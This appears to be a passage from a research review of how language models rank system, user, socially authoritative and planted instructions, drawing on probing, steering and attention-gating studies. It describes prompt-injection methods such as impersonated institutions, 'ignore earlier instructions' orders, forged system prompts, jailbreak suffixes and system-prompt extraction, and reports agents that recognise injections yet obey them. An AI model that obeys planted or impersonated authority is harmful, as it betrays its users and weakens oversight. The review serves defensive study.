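| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

The social cues score higher in every row. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from pretraining text, and that these hierarchies may influence models more than later training on roles does.

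The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Suppose a model ignores the labels completely, and let *n* be the share of replies that don't follow exactly one of the constraints. Because each constraint gets the higher label half the time, the model would follow the higher-ranked one in

(1 − *n*) / 2

of cases, which can be as much as 50%. Most of the social figures in the table are below that. They could come from a model that pays no attention to chief executives, and the published tables don't give *n* for these prompts. The system figures are so low because the models actively favoured the user's constraint, which came later and stood beside the task. Moving both constraints into one message removes that handicap, whatever the labels say.

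GPT-4o-mini's scores of 56% to 62% are harder to explain without some effect of status. Claude's score for majorities is also just above 50%, but it is the average of 75.6% with the two constraints in one order and 30.8% with them in the other, so their order mattered a great deal.

A label such as "the chief executive requires" may also work as a statement about precedence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models working with a partner. Describing the partner's credentials produced an asymmetry of 6%, which was not statistically significant, while stating whose judgement takes precedence produced one of 35%. On this evidence, the models responded mainly to being told whom to defer to, and much less to signs of status that a person would notice unprompted.

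### How Llama-3.1-8B handles the two kinds of conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for a difference between system prompts and social cues, using 120,000 prompts modelled on those of Geng and colleagues. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would obey one constraint, the other or neither, with an AUROC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict. Most of this information was available by about layer 10 of 32. The directions for the three social cues resembled one another, but the direction that predicted obedience to the system prompt was nearly unrelated to them. The model therefore doesn't seem to represent a system instruction and an appeal to the majority as two cases of the same thing.

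Zeng also estimated how much each constraint contributed to the first word of the reply. For a token *t* in the prompt and a predicted word *y*, the direct contribution through attention is

*c*(*t*) = Σ (attention weight on *t*) × (value vector of *t*, projected onto *y*)

summed over all heads and layers. The value vector is the information a head copies from a token. Adding up *c*(*t*) over the words of each constraint gives two totals, and dividing each by their sum gives its share.

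The system constraint's share was at least as large as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's was at least as large as the minority's in 71%. The two shares had opposite signs in 25.6% of system-user conflicts and 16.4% of majority-minority conflicts. Zeng takes opposite signs as evidence that the model detects a conflict, and concludes that it detects system-user conflicts more often but has no stable rule for settling them in the system's favour.

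The numbers give that reading only limited support. The method explains the word that the model is about to produce, so if the model usually obeys the user, the user's words will usually appear to have contributed more. The 6.5% is close to the 6.8% of replies that followed the system prompt. Dividing by the sum is also misleading when the sum is negative. If the system's words contribute −3 and the user's +1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the system's words appear to have contributed more even though they counted against the chosen word.

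The steering experiment tried to borrow the model's respect for majorities. Zeng took the average activation for majority-minority conflicts at layer 12, subtracted the average for system-user conflicts, and added the difference to new system-user prompts:

**h′** = **h** + α(**μ**_majority − **μ**_system)

Here α sets the steering strength. In one example, the user asked for the capital of China in at least 30 words, while the system prompt required fewer than five. Stronger steering shortened the answer, as the system prompt required, but it also shortened the answer when the roles were reversed and the system prompt required the long one. In another pair, the model used the word "like" 20 times when the system prompt asked for at least ten, and 339 times when it asked for fewer than two.

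Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction-following whoever gives the instruction. One likely reason is that the activations came from the last token of the prompt. By then the model has read both instructions and combined them into something close to a decision, so the vector can't strengthen one source over the other. And if the directions for system obedience and for deference to majorities are unrelated, subtracting one average from the other won't transfer the deference.

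The examples clearly show that steering failed to restore the system's authority, but they are weaker evidence that steering increased compliance. There are only a few examples, a random vector of the same length also shortened some answers, and 339 repetitions of one word look more like a breakdown than obedience.

Zeng and colleagues had far more success when they changed each instruction separately. In the attention heads that favoured the user, they multiplied the value vectors of the system's constraint by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. This raised obedience to the system from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The result shows that the model could follow the system's constraint once that constraint had enough weight, but not that it recognised which words were privileged, because the researchers had to specify them. Reversing the method reduced obedience to the chief executive from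 42.1% to 14.9%.

Deference to experts may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations either. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters medical questions with a wrong hint. When the hint came from a qualified physician, accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly fell to between 15% and 34%. The same hint lowered accuracy least when it came from a first-year student. Adding the activation change that the physician's hint caused on a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the wrong answers, but adding the average change across questions did no better than adding a random vector.

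### Claimed institutions in long documents

An attacker can also claim authority. Liu and colleagues asked models to review papers, screen résumés, summarise emails and review code. They planted a message in each document requesting a favourable outcome or, in the emails, a link in the summary. Some messages used syntactic attacks, such as a false statement that the task was finished or an order to ignore earlier instructions. In others, the attacker posed as an institution or a senior person, such as the conference organisers or a hiring manager. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the combined syntactic attack and the claim of authority.

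| Task | GPT-4o, synthetic documents: syntax | GPT-4o, synthetic documents: authority | Llama-3.1-8B, real documents: syntax | Llama-3.1-8B, real documents: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 56 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening | 18 | 76 | 40 | 42 |
| Email summary | 3 | 69 | 93 | 100 |
| Code review | 34 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

On the synthetic documents, the claim of authority did at least as well as every syntactic attack on all eight models in the main test, and usually much better. It also works on newer models. On GPT-5.6, it succeeded 61% of the time averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% for the same outcome without an attack. Against Llama on real documents, however, it did barely better than the syntactic attack.

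The two kinds of attack differ in length and content as well as in their claim to authority. In the paper-review task, the syntactic messages are a sentence or two long, while the authority message is a paragraph that also praises the paper, mentions awards, answers possible objections and threatens that a low score will make the review invalid. Any of these differences could have helped.

Three of the tasks ask for a judgement, so a message saying that the organisers have already accepted a paper may work as evidence about the paper, much as the physician's hint did, rather than as an order. The email task is a better test because adding a stranger's link takes little judgement, and there the gap on GPT-4o was 66 percentage points. But even this doesn't show that the claim gave the text a system prompt's authority, because for the GPT models Liu and colleagues put the whole document in the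 user's message, and users are allowed to give instructions.

In other tests, claiming authority had no special advantage. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that openly telling the agent to break its rules succeeded as often as impersonating an authority or the user. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared four framings. Out of 20 attempts each, telling the agent that it now had a different function succeeded 15 times, authority 12, a helpful tone 11, and neutral wording 5. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that almost any framing works better than neutral wording.

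### Which attacks the cues could explain

Position mostly helps the defender, because someone who plants text in a web page can't put it at the start of the model's input. Position could still explain why some attacks succeed without imitating anyone. If the model no longer processes a rule deep in a long system prompt as a system rule, a plain request may be enough to defeat it. That would fit the many short, direct questions that won in Lambda's contest. The contest ran on gpt-oss-20b, the model in which Ye and colleagues measured the decline.

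The same measurements make it harder to explain why forged system prompts work. If genuine tags at token 100 leave Systemness at about 5%, imitation tags deep in a tool result should not raise it any higher. When such forgeries work on gpt-oss-20b, they may make the text look like a user's request or just make it stand out.

The task shortcut may explain why models follow planted steps that resemble the agent's normal work. A model that has learned to follow instructions for certain kinds of task might follow another such instruction wherever it appears. So far, the direct evidence comes from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 and fine-tuned on about 50 system instructions. Models trained on a much wider range of tasks may not have this weakness.

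The idea that models respond to a speaker's claimed authority fits the strategies that imitate a more authoritative speaker, including the override in Lambda's contest that named a relevant committee. The effect of such claims on recent models depends heavily on the test. In Jain and colleagues' paper-review battles, invented authority almost never beat GPT-5.4, whereas the long message from Liu and colleagues succeeded more than half the time on the later GPT-5.6. The defender's task in those battles was to judge an author's rebuttal, and a model may discount a claim from someone arguing a case that it would accept from a document it had only been asked to process.

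## Does a model that obeys the wrong party know whose instruction it is?

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to upload a file, and it uploads the file. It may have mistaken the instruction for the user's, or it may have correctly identified the page as the source and followed the instruction anyway. The two failures produce the same behavior but need different fixes. Marking sources more clearly could fix the first, but would do little for a model that already identifies the source correctly.

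Resistance is just as ambiguous. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may ignore the command because it recognises tool output as data, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. They conclude from their role probes that prompt injection is a failure of perception. Other researchers have found models that detect a conflict or an injection and still obey the wrong party, but a model can detect a conflict between instructions without knowing who gave each one.

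### How much authority the system channel adds

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a format for structured data) or in plain prose. They used 50 tasks, five wordings of each instruction and both ways of assigning the two instructions to system and user. Including controls, each model received 114,800 prompts. A script checked which instruction each reply followed. When a prompt contained only one of the instructions, every model followed it at least 94% of the time, so the instructions weren't hard in themselves.

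In conflicts, the models followed the system between 10% and 96% of the time. That rate alone can't show whether a model respects the system role, because the model might simply favour whichever instruction comes first. The researchers therefore also put both instructions in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Their System Authority Delta is

SAD = S − F

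where S is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the system's instruction and not the user's, and F is the share in which it follows the same instruction when that instruction merely comes first in a user message. Both rates are averages over the two assignments, so a fixed preference for prose over JSON cancels out.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the system prompt asks for a bulleted list and the user asks for a numbered one.

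| Invented model | S: two channels | F: one user message | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

Model A follows system instructions most often, but it would follow the same instructions just as often without the system role. Model B follows system instructions less often than Model A, but three times as often as it would without the system role. Model C is less likely to follow an instruction from the system than the same instruction from the user.

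The real models fell into three groups. Gemma-4-31B (delta +0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and the small Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) followed the system more than the control predicted. Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26) and Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) followed it less. The system channel made almost no difference to Gemma-3-27B (+0.02) or Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03). A user message that cancelled all earlier instructions cut both Llama models' obedience to the system to 2% or less, but caused no comparable drop in the three models with positive deltas.

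A delta far from zero in either direction shows that moving an instruction into the system message changes the model's behavior. Llama-3.1-8B follows the system in only 10% of conflicts, but its delta of −0.29 shows that the move affects it. It may not be responding to the role, though, because the move also puts a message boundary between that instruction and the task, and leaves the user's instruction alone beside the task. A delta near zero is harder to interpret, because the model could be unable to tell the roles apart, or it could distinguish them but give them equal weight.

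Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. Its chat template has no separate system role and puts system text into the user's turn, so the model gets almost the same input in both conditions, and its delta is close to zero, as it should be. It commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies, more than any other model. A model can evidently detect a conflict between instructions without a reliable signal of which one has priority.

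### Predicting the winner and identifying the source

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B obeys the user because it never processes the conflict. They trained linear probes to predict which side the reply would follow, using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only surface features (the pair of instructions, their wordings and which side had which instruction) scored 0.80. For Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes used activations from the reply itself, so they may partly reflect an answer already under way. They scored 0.95 at the last token of the reply on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 at the first token on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for surface features.

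The gap may exaggerate how much the activations add. The surface classifier has one term for the pair and one for the assignment, but none for their combination. A model that ignores roles and always prefers prose to JSON would follow the system when the system asks for prose, and the user when the user does. If it prefers the first instruction in some pairs and the second in others, only the combination of pair and assignment predicts which party it follows. The activations could reflect that combination, since by the end of the prompt they may already encode that the response will be prose.

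Even if a probe perfectly predicted which instruction the model follows, that wouldn't show that the model knows where each instruction came from. Every conflict prompt has one instruction in system tags followed by another in user tags. Because this arrangement never varies, a probe trained on these prompts can't learn to detect the source. It learns to distinguish prompts where the model follows the system instruction from prompts where it doesn't. A model that took both instructions to be the user's would still have to choose one, and a probe could predict its choice equally well. To decode the source, a probe would have to identify an instruction's role when its wording and position are held fixed, regardless of what the model then does with it. The role probes of Ye and colleagues come closer to doing this.

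The outcome signal doesn't look like a general judgement about rank either. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when they trained and tested it on the same category. If each model settled every conflict by comparing ranks in the same way, the probes should have transferred better.

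### Steering the decision

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome in Llama-3.1-8B, using four of the 41 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a probe at layer 12 and took the direction towards obeying the system. They averaged the four directions and added the result to the model's activations as it wrote. This raised obedience to the system from 0.132 to 0.530. At a lower strength, obedience was 0.395 with the average direction and between 0.11 and 0.26 with the four directions used separately.

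These rates exclude broken text, because steering can produce replies that count as obedient but are useless. One setting appeared to reach a rate of 0.276, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes reached only 0.156. The method that found this direction, like the least squares probes for birth years, gives extra weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, and the model may not use those directions.

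The average direction clearly affects the model's choice, but it may not represent the system's authority. It worked when the system asked for plain text or the present tense, and failed when the system asked for JSON or the past tense. For those two pairs, it may just push the model towards plain text and the present tense, whichever format or tense the system asks for. Some of the present-tense successes were also false, because the checking script accepted replies in the future tense.

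The other two pairs are better evidence because a preference for one output can't explain their results. Steering worked with bulleted and numbered lists, and with two different opening words, whichever version the system requested. But the system's instruction always came first, so the direction could represent "follow the earlier instruction" rather than "follow the system". Steering the model with both instructions in one user message would help to distinguish these, because it should have an effect there only if the direction represents order.

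### Giving the privileged text more weight

Zeng and colleagues intervened earlier, on the text of the instructions instead of the decision. V-Steer, their method of reweighting the two instructions, is what raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system to 83.5%. Across three Llama and Qwen models, it raised obedience in simple conflicts from below 18% to between 70% and 92%.

V-Steer changes only the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the reply. Changing a random half of the heads instead gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 58.6%, and changing only the heads that V-Steer leaves alone gave 5.4%, slightly below the unmodified model. Changing every head worked about as well as V-Steer but produced 14 times as many repetitive replies, though these were still rare.

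When the system prompt also told the model to always follow the constraint, almost the same attention heads still favoured the user, and obedience never rose above 32%.

Every version of V-Steer needs outside information about which text is privileged. A simpler version uses the template's markers to find the system and user messages, then strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. It usually did nearly as well. Another version uses the model's attention patterns to look for the two conflicting passages, but still relies on the template to decide which one is the system's. It scored 34.2%, compared with 82.9% for the simpler version.

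V-Steer was less successful outside simple formatting conflicts. On a broader benchmark, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to revealing its system prompt only from 11.3% to 19.4%. On tasks with instructions injected into tool results, the model scored zero with and without V-Steer. It also scored zero when the injected text agreed with the higher-ranked instruction, so its failure there isn't evidence about authority.

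The simpler version also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting lowered the score only to 64.2% and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%.

### What the reasoning shows

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives another way to locate the failure. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them, and carrying out that decision in the reply. They assign each failure to the first stage at which the written reasoning, or trace, goes wrong.

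The tests placed 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user message. Each length was tested with 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as protecting a secret. The models generally failed more often in longer conversations, especially in the rule conflicts, but they failed at different stages.

In the rule conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution when there were no exchanges in between. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed at identification, as its traces omitted or misstated a relevant instruction. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed the same shift but failed much less often overall. In the safety conflicts, Gemma rarely failed at any length, while Qwen failed more often, mostly at resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as the conversation grew, mostly at realisation.

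Realisation failures can happen even when a model has sided with the right party. In one example, the system prompt said that the reply must not contain a secret code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The prohibition appeared in the trace, but the reply included the code. Claude sometimes quoted a protected phrase while refusing to reveal it.

The three stages don't cleanly separate mistaking an instruction's source from ranking that source wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh define both as resolution failures, along with overlooking a conflict, but their scoring rules assign a failure to identification if the trace shows no recognition of the conflict. Some identification failures may therefore come from models that mentioned both instructions but didn't recognise that they conflicted.

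Traces are also imperfect evidence of what happens inside a model. A model could represent an instruction that it never mentions, or mention one that has no effect on its answer. Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as diagnostic evidence rather than an infallible record of the computation. They also rely on a language model to label the trace, and tell that model in advance which instructions conflict and which should take priority.

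Answers to direct questions suggest that a model often retains the instruction it disobeys. In the test where Gemma's obedience to an English-only rule fell to zero after eight exchanges, the researchers also asked it whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. It answered almost perfectly at every conversation length. When asked a similar question in the larger set of rule conflicts, it flagged 99.6% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the compatible messages.

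But the model may be able to answer this question without identifying the source. The system's instruction always came first, so the model would only have to detect that a later message contradicts an earlier one. A fairer test would sometimes put the lower-ranked instruction first.

Noticing the conflict didn't always prevent failure. Kariyappa and Suh built a monitor that uses a second copy of the model to look for conflicts. When it finds one, it adds a warning and restarts the reply. Against an attacker that revised its attempts, the monitor cut successful attacks on Gemma by 56% and on GPT-5.3 by 45%. But it had detected the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded.

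### Registering an injection and obeying it

Agents show a similar gap between detecting an attack and resisting it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using tasks, attacks and system prompts that the probes had not seen. The probes' AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98, although the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data, which inflates the results a little.

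The models often obeyed anyway. In difficult settings, attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 47.2% on Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's reasoning in 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk.

This is the most direct evidence here of a model recognising a problem and failing to act on it. But an injection probe doesn't detect the source itself. Two models already carried the signal before any chat training, when the researchers gave them the conversations as plain text without chat tokens. The probe could be detecting an instruction that doesn't fit its surroundings, and a model might notice the mismatch and still mistake the instruction for the user's.

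The researchers also had each model choose between paired statements at the start of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B's preference for the statement that a tool output contained a directive predicted an injection with an AUROC of 0.947. This comes closer to identifying the source, but the statement already mentions a tool output, so the model only had to judge whether there was a directive.

Changing the models' reasoning can make them much more resistant to injections. Whenever the probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. The attack success rate fell to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b and 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. Adding the warning on every turn reduced the attack success rate about as much, but gpt-oss-20b then completed only 56.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.8% when the warning was added only after a detection. Both models can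 evidently pick out the injected instruction when prompted to look for it.

It isn't clear whether a stronger internal sign of an injection helps a model resist it. Gupta and Tembey found that a probe trained to detect injections separated failed attacks from harmless documents better than it separated successful ones. On Qwen3.6-35B, its AUROC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones, and Gemma-4-26B showed the same pattern. This would make sense if obvious attacks are easy both to recognise and to reject. But their version of Dong and colleagues' probe did better on successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.812 for failed ones on the same Qwen model.

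The defence BASIS includes an injection detector that had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. The same detector scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained for that purpose averaged 0.953. This suggests that the signal that an injection is present is largely separate from the signal that the model will follow it.

### Why gpt-oss-20b seems to contradict itself

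Two sets of results on gpt-oss-20b seem at first to conflict. Ye and colleagues found that wording affects the model's role readings more than tags do, and that system tags inserted at token 100 had no visible effect on Systemness. Yet in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark, the model gains 0.20 from the system channel.

In the role-probe tests, the text sounded like one role but had another role's tag, usually text that sounded like a user in a tool result. The benchmark puts the same short instruction in either channel, so its wording gives no clue to its role. The tag may matter when it is the only cue but be outweighed when the wording strongly suggests another role. The role probes learned from the tag alone, so they could only work if the tag had some effect.

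Position may also matter. In the benchmark, the system's instruction comes near the start, but so does the first instruction in the control, so distance from the start is unlikely to explain the whole 0.20. The system tags at token 100 came after a stretch of untagged conversation, which is an unusual place for them. The model may respond to system tags only where it normally sees them.

The kind of task could also contribute, since a request for bullets or capitals is probably closer to the conflicts used in hierarchy training than a planted command to upload passwords is. The gain from the channel is also modest. Rewording the system prompt to claim absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by another 0.27 over the plain wording, so the stated authority mattered at least as much as the channel. The same change had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

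The role probe's readings only partly predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the system or the user when their instructions conflicted. Perceived role may be just one of several influences on the model's decision, and the probe may miss the others.

So the two results are compatible, and gpt-oss-20b could fail in both ways. It may sometimes mistake a well-imitated user message for a real one, and at other times identify the source correctly but give it too little weight. To find out, researchers would need to vary tag, wording and position independently in the same conflicts, and record both the role readings and which instruction the model follows.

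### When the email is a legitimate request

All of these tests assume the experimenter knows which party is the wrong one, but in real tasks that depends on the context. In Kariyappa and Suh's email example, the same message is data when the user asks for a summary of new mail and a request when the user asks for replies. A model that acts on the message in the second case hasn't confused the sender with the user, because the user asked it to deal with the sender's request.

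Developers differ in how strictly they tie an instruction's authority to its source. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules give tool outputs no authority to instruct by default, while Anthropic's ranking for Claude is explicitly not strict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats privilege as a property of each instruction and criticises the usual scheme for giving equal privilege to everything in the same type of message. On that view, a model that read the message's tag correctly would still lack the information it needs to rank the instructions inside.

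Ignoring all low-priority text doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a low-priority instruction may fit the user's task, and that a document may merely report a command. Gupta and Tembey mention a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which defences that had looked effective in fixed tests also blocked helpful instructions from outside sources.

This makes the role readings harder to interpret. If a model represents a delegated request much like a user's, the result of a role probe would look like confusion, even though the model may be treating the request correctly. Even the formatting conflicts are somewhat ambiguous, because a system line that only asks for bullets could be a default that the user is free to change.

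Even given this objection, an agent is wrong to upload passwords when the user asked for a summary, because nobody delegated that decision to the web page. But the objection is compatible with the mistake that required-step attacks suggest, in which the model ranks the page below the user and still misjudges how much the user's request authorised.

A suitable test would keep the planted text and its tag fixed and vary only whether the user's request authorises the action. If the model tracks both the text's source and what the user has delegated, its internal representation of the source should stay the same while its action changes.

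## How does attacker text gain influence through attention, and what changes when that route is narrowed?

Planted text can affect the reply only through attention heads, so a researcher can limit how much later tokens attend to an attack, without changing its text, and test whether the model still obeys it. Attacks with no readable meaning are a useful place to start because a readable message can't explain their success.

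### Suffixes that nobody can read

The token search that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 produces strings of mostly unrelated word fragments. Adding one of these strings to the end of a harmful request can get a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. These suffixes don't name a speaker, forge a turn or describe a task, so they can't be sorted by the signal they imitate. Some are far more universal than others, meaning they work on many requests the search never used.

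Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied about 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They first used two tests to find out which tokens the suffix acts on. In an attention knockout, the researcher zeroes the attention from one group of tokens to another and lets the model reply. If the attack now fails, it depended on that connection. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into the same positions in another, for example from a successful attack into a failed one. If the second run then succeeds, the copied activations were enough to make the attack work.

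The tests located the effect in the last template tokens before the reply, the few role tags that close the user's message and open the model's turn. This is partly expected, because the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so anything that influences that word has to reach that token. But the attack depends mainly on what happens before the model writes anything, even though the model could attend directly to the suffix when computing every later word.

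Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of what the template tokens receive comes from the suffix. At a given layer, the attention output **o** at a token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it can read:

**o** = Σ_j **o**_j, with **o**_j = Σ_h *a*_jh **v**_jh

Here *a*_jh is the attention weight that head *h* gives to token *j*, and **v**_jh is the information the head copies from it. The dominance score of a stretch of text *S* is the dot product of its contribution with the total:

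dominance of *S* = (Σ_{j in S} **o**_j) · **o**

Dividing the scores by the squared length of **o** turns them into shares that add up to 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's share is 12/16, or 0.75. The suffix's share can exceed 1 if the rest of the prompt has a negative score.

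The dominance score measures how much of a token's incoming information comes from one source, whatever the model does with that information. It is more informative than attention weights alone, since a head can give a token a lot of weight and copy very little from it. Zeng's measure for conflicting instructions instead estimated how much each word pushed the model towards the next word.

The optimised suffixes had unusually high dominance, and the more universal suffixes had higher dominance. One possible explanation is that when a suffix supplies most of the information at the point where the model decides whether to refuse, the request has little influence on that decision, so the suffix works regardless of the request. The model can still answer the request because it can attend to it directly while generating the reply.

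The link with universality is a correlation across suffixes, but the mitigation tests cause and effect. Weakening the attention components that carry the suffix's influence at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks. The suffixes therefore depend on this route for much of their success, though perhaps not all of it.

### Influence over the reply is not impersonation

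This does not show that the model mistakes the suffix's role, even though the suffix acts on the role tags themselves. These attacks are jailbreaks, and the harmful request and the suffix are both in the user's message already, so the suffix would gain nothing by being mistaken for the user's text. The dominance score also does not measure which role the model assigns to the suffix. It would be just as high whether the model correctly recognised the text as the user's or mistook it for a system message.

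*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later tokens than their meaning seems to justify. The first token of a prompt and punctuation marks are often sinks too. Reducing the influence of the sinks in the suffix lowered attack success by up to 84%. The paper traced the effect to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations associated with declining a request. The sinks gradually weaken the model's activation along this direction from layer to layer.

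On this account, the suffix weakens the refusal without changing which role the model assigns to the text. A nonsense string could still change the assigned role by accident, and applying role probes to the suffix tokens would show whether it does. Until then, high influence is weak evidence of perceived authority. This also applies to readable attacks, since a forged user message, for instance, may gain influence just by standing out from the page around it.

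### Heads that turn from one instruction to another

A prompt injection contains an instruction that competes with the original one, so researchers can measure which of the two an attention head attends to. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary inputs with inputs that contained a planted instruction, in five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With the planted instruction present, the last token of the prompt attended less to the original instruction and more to the planted one in some heads, a shift they call the distraction effect. Across several types of hand-written attack, the more successful types left less attention on the original instruction.

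Very few attention heads are needed to detect an attack. Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a crude order to ignore the previous instruction. In Llama-3-8B, they kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. The average attention these heads paid to the original instruction separated attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.986 on a public dataset, compared with 0.821 for the average over all heads.

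The effect doesn't seem to require the instruction and the data to have different message roles. In four of the models, the original instruction was in the system prompt and the data was in the user's message. For Gemma-2-9B, both were in the user's message, separated only by a line that introduced the text, and the detector worked just as well. An attention head may attend to whichever text looks most like the instruction to carry out next.

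The effect is also less general than it first appeared. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test with the same five models. The average AUROC was 0.97 on the short inputs of the original study, but 0.57 on AgentDojo tasks, where the attack sits inside a long tool result. Using AgentDojo data to choose the attention heads raised the AgentDojo average only to 0.62.

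The reason appears to be that in an agent's task, many heads pay relatively more attention to the user's request when an attack is present. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads did this, and Attention Tracker discards such heads. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier that could use heads that shift in either direction, the AUROC on AgentDojo reached 0.94. The exact percentage of heads isn't reliable, because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples and about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when they resampled the data. But the results don't fit a simple account in which an attack just shifts attention from the user's request to the attacker's text.

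Both detectors also compare inputs that contain an attack with inputs that don't, rather than comparing attacks the model obeyed with attacks it resisted. Like the injection probes of Dong and colleagues, they could therefore be detecting that the model was exposed to an attack, whether or not it obeyed. Testing whether obedience depends on this attention requires changing the attention.

### A gate for each head

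In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a small set of adjustable gates to two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B. The software around the model labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. Trusted text normally covers the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output. Tool results are untrusted, and template tokens are the role tags. Each attention head has a separate gate for each combination of the reading token's label and the label of the token it reads.

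A head normally gives every token a score *s* and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With gates, the share of token *j* becomes

share of *j* = *g*_j exp(*s*_j) / Σ_k *g*_k exp(*s*_k)

where each gate *g* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives one trusted token and one untrusted token equal scores. Without gates, each gets a share of 0.5. With a gate of 1 for the trusted token and 0.1 for the untrusted one, the shares are 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or 0.91 and 0.09. Only the ratio between gates matters, because multiplying all of them by the same number changes nothing.

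The formula also shows that a gate only narrows the route. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the score by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so planted text regains an equal share of attention if its score rises by that much. Longer text can also offset the gate, since ten untrusted tokens with a gate of 0.1 together get as much attention as one trusted token with the same score. And because the model's own output counts as trusted, the gate no longer applies to an instruction once the model repeats it in its reasoning.

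The training adjusts only the gates and leaves the model's weights alone. For gpt-oss-20b, that means 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. Both defences learned from the same preference examples. (SecAlign here means the improved training method behind Meta-SecAlign.)

### Reading a tool result without obeying it

With the gates that Shilov and colleagues trained, gpt-oss-20b mostly stopped following instructions planted in tool results but still used those results to complete tasks. On AgentDojo's standard written attack, the undefended model followed the planted instruction 23.8% of the time and completed 53.6% of the user's tasks. With the gates, attack success fell to between 1.1% and 3.4%, depending on how strongly they were trained, and the model completed 60% to 65% of the tasks. The fall in attack success would mean little if the model had also stopped completing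 tasks, because a model that can't read tool results can't follow instructions in them.

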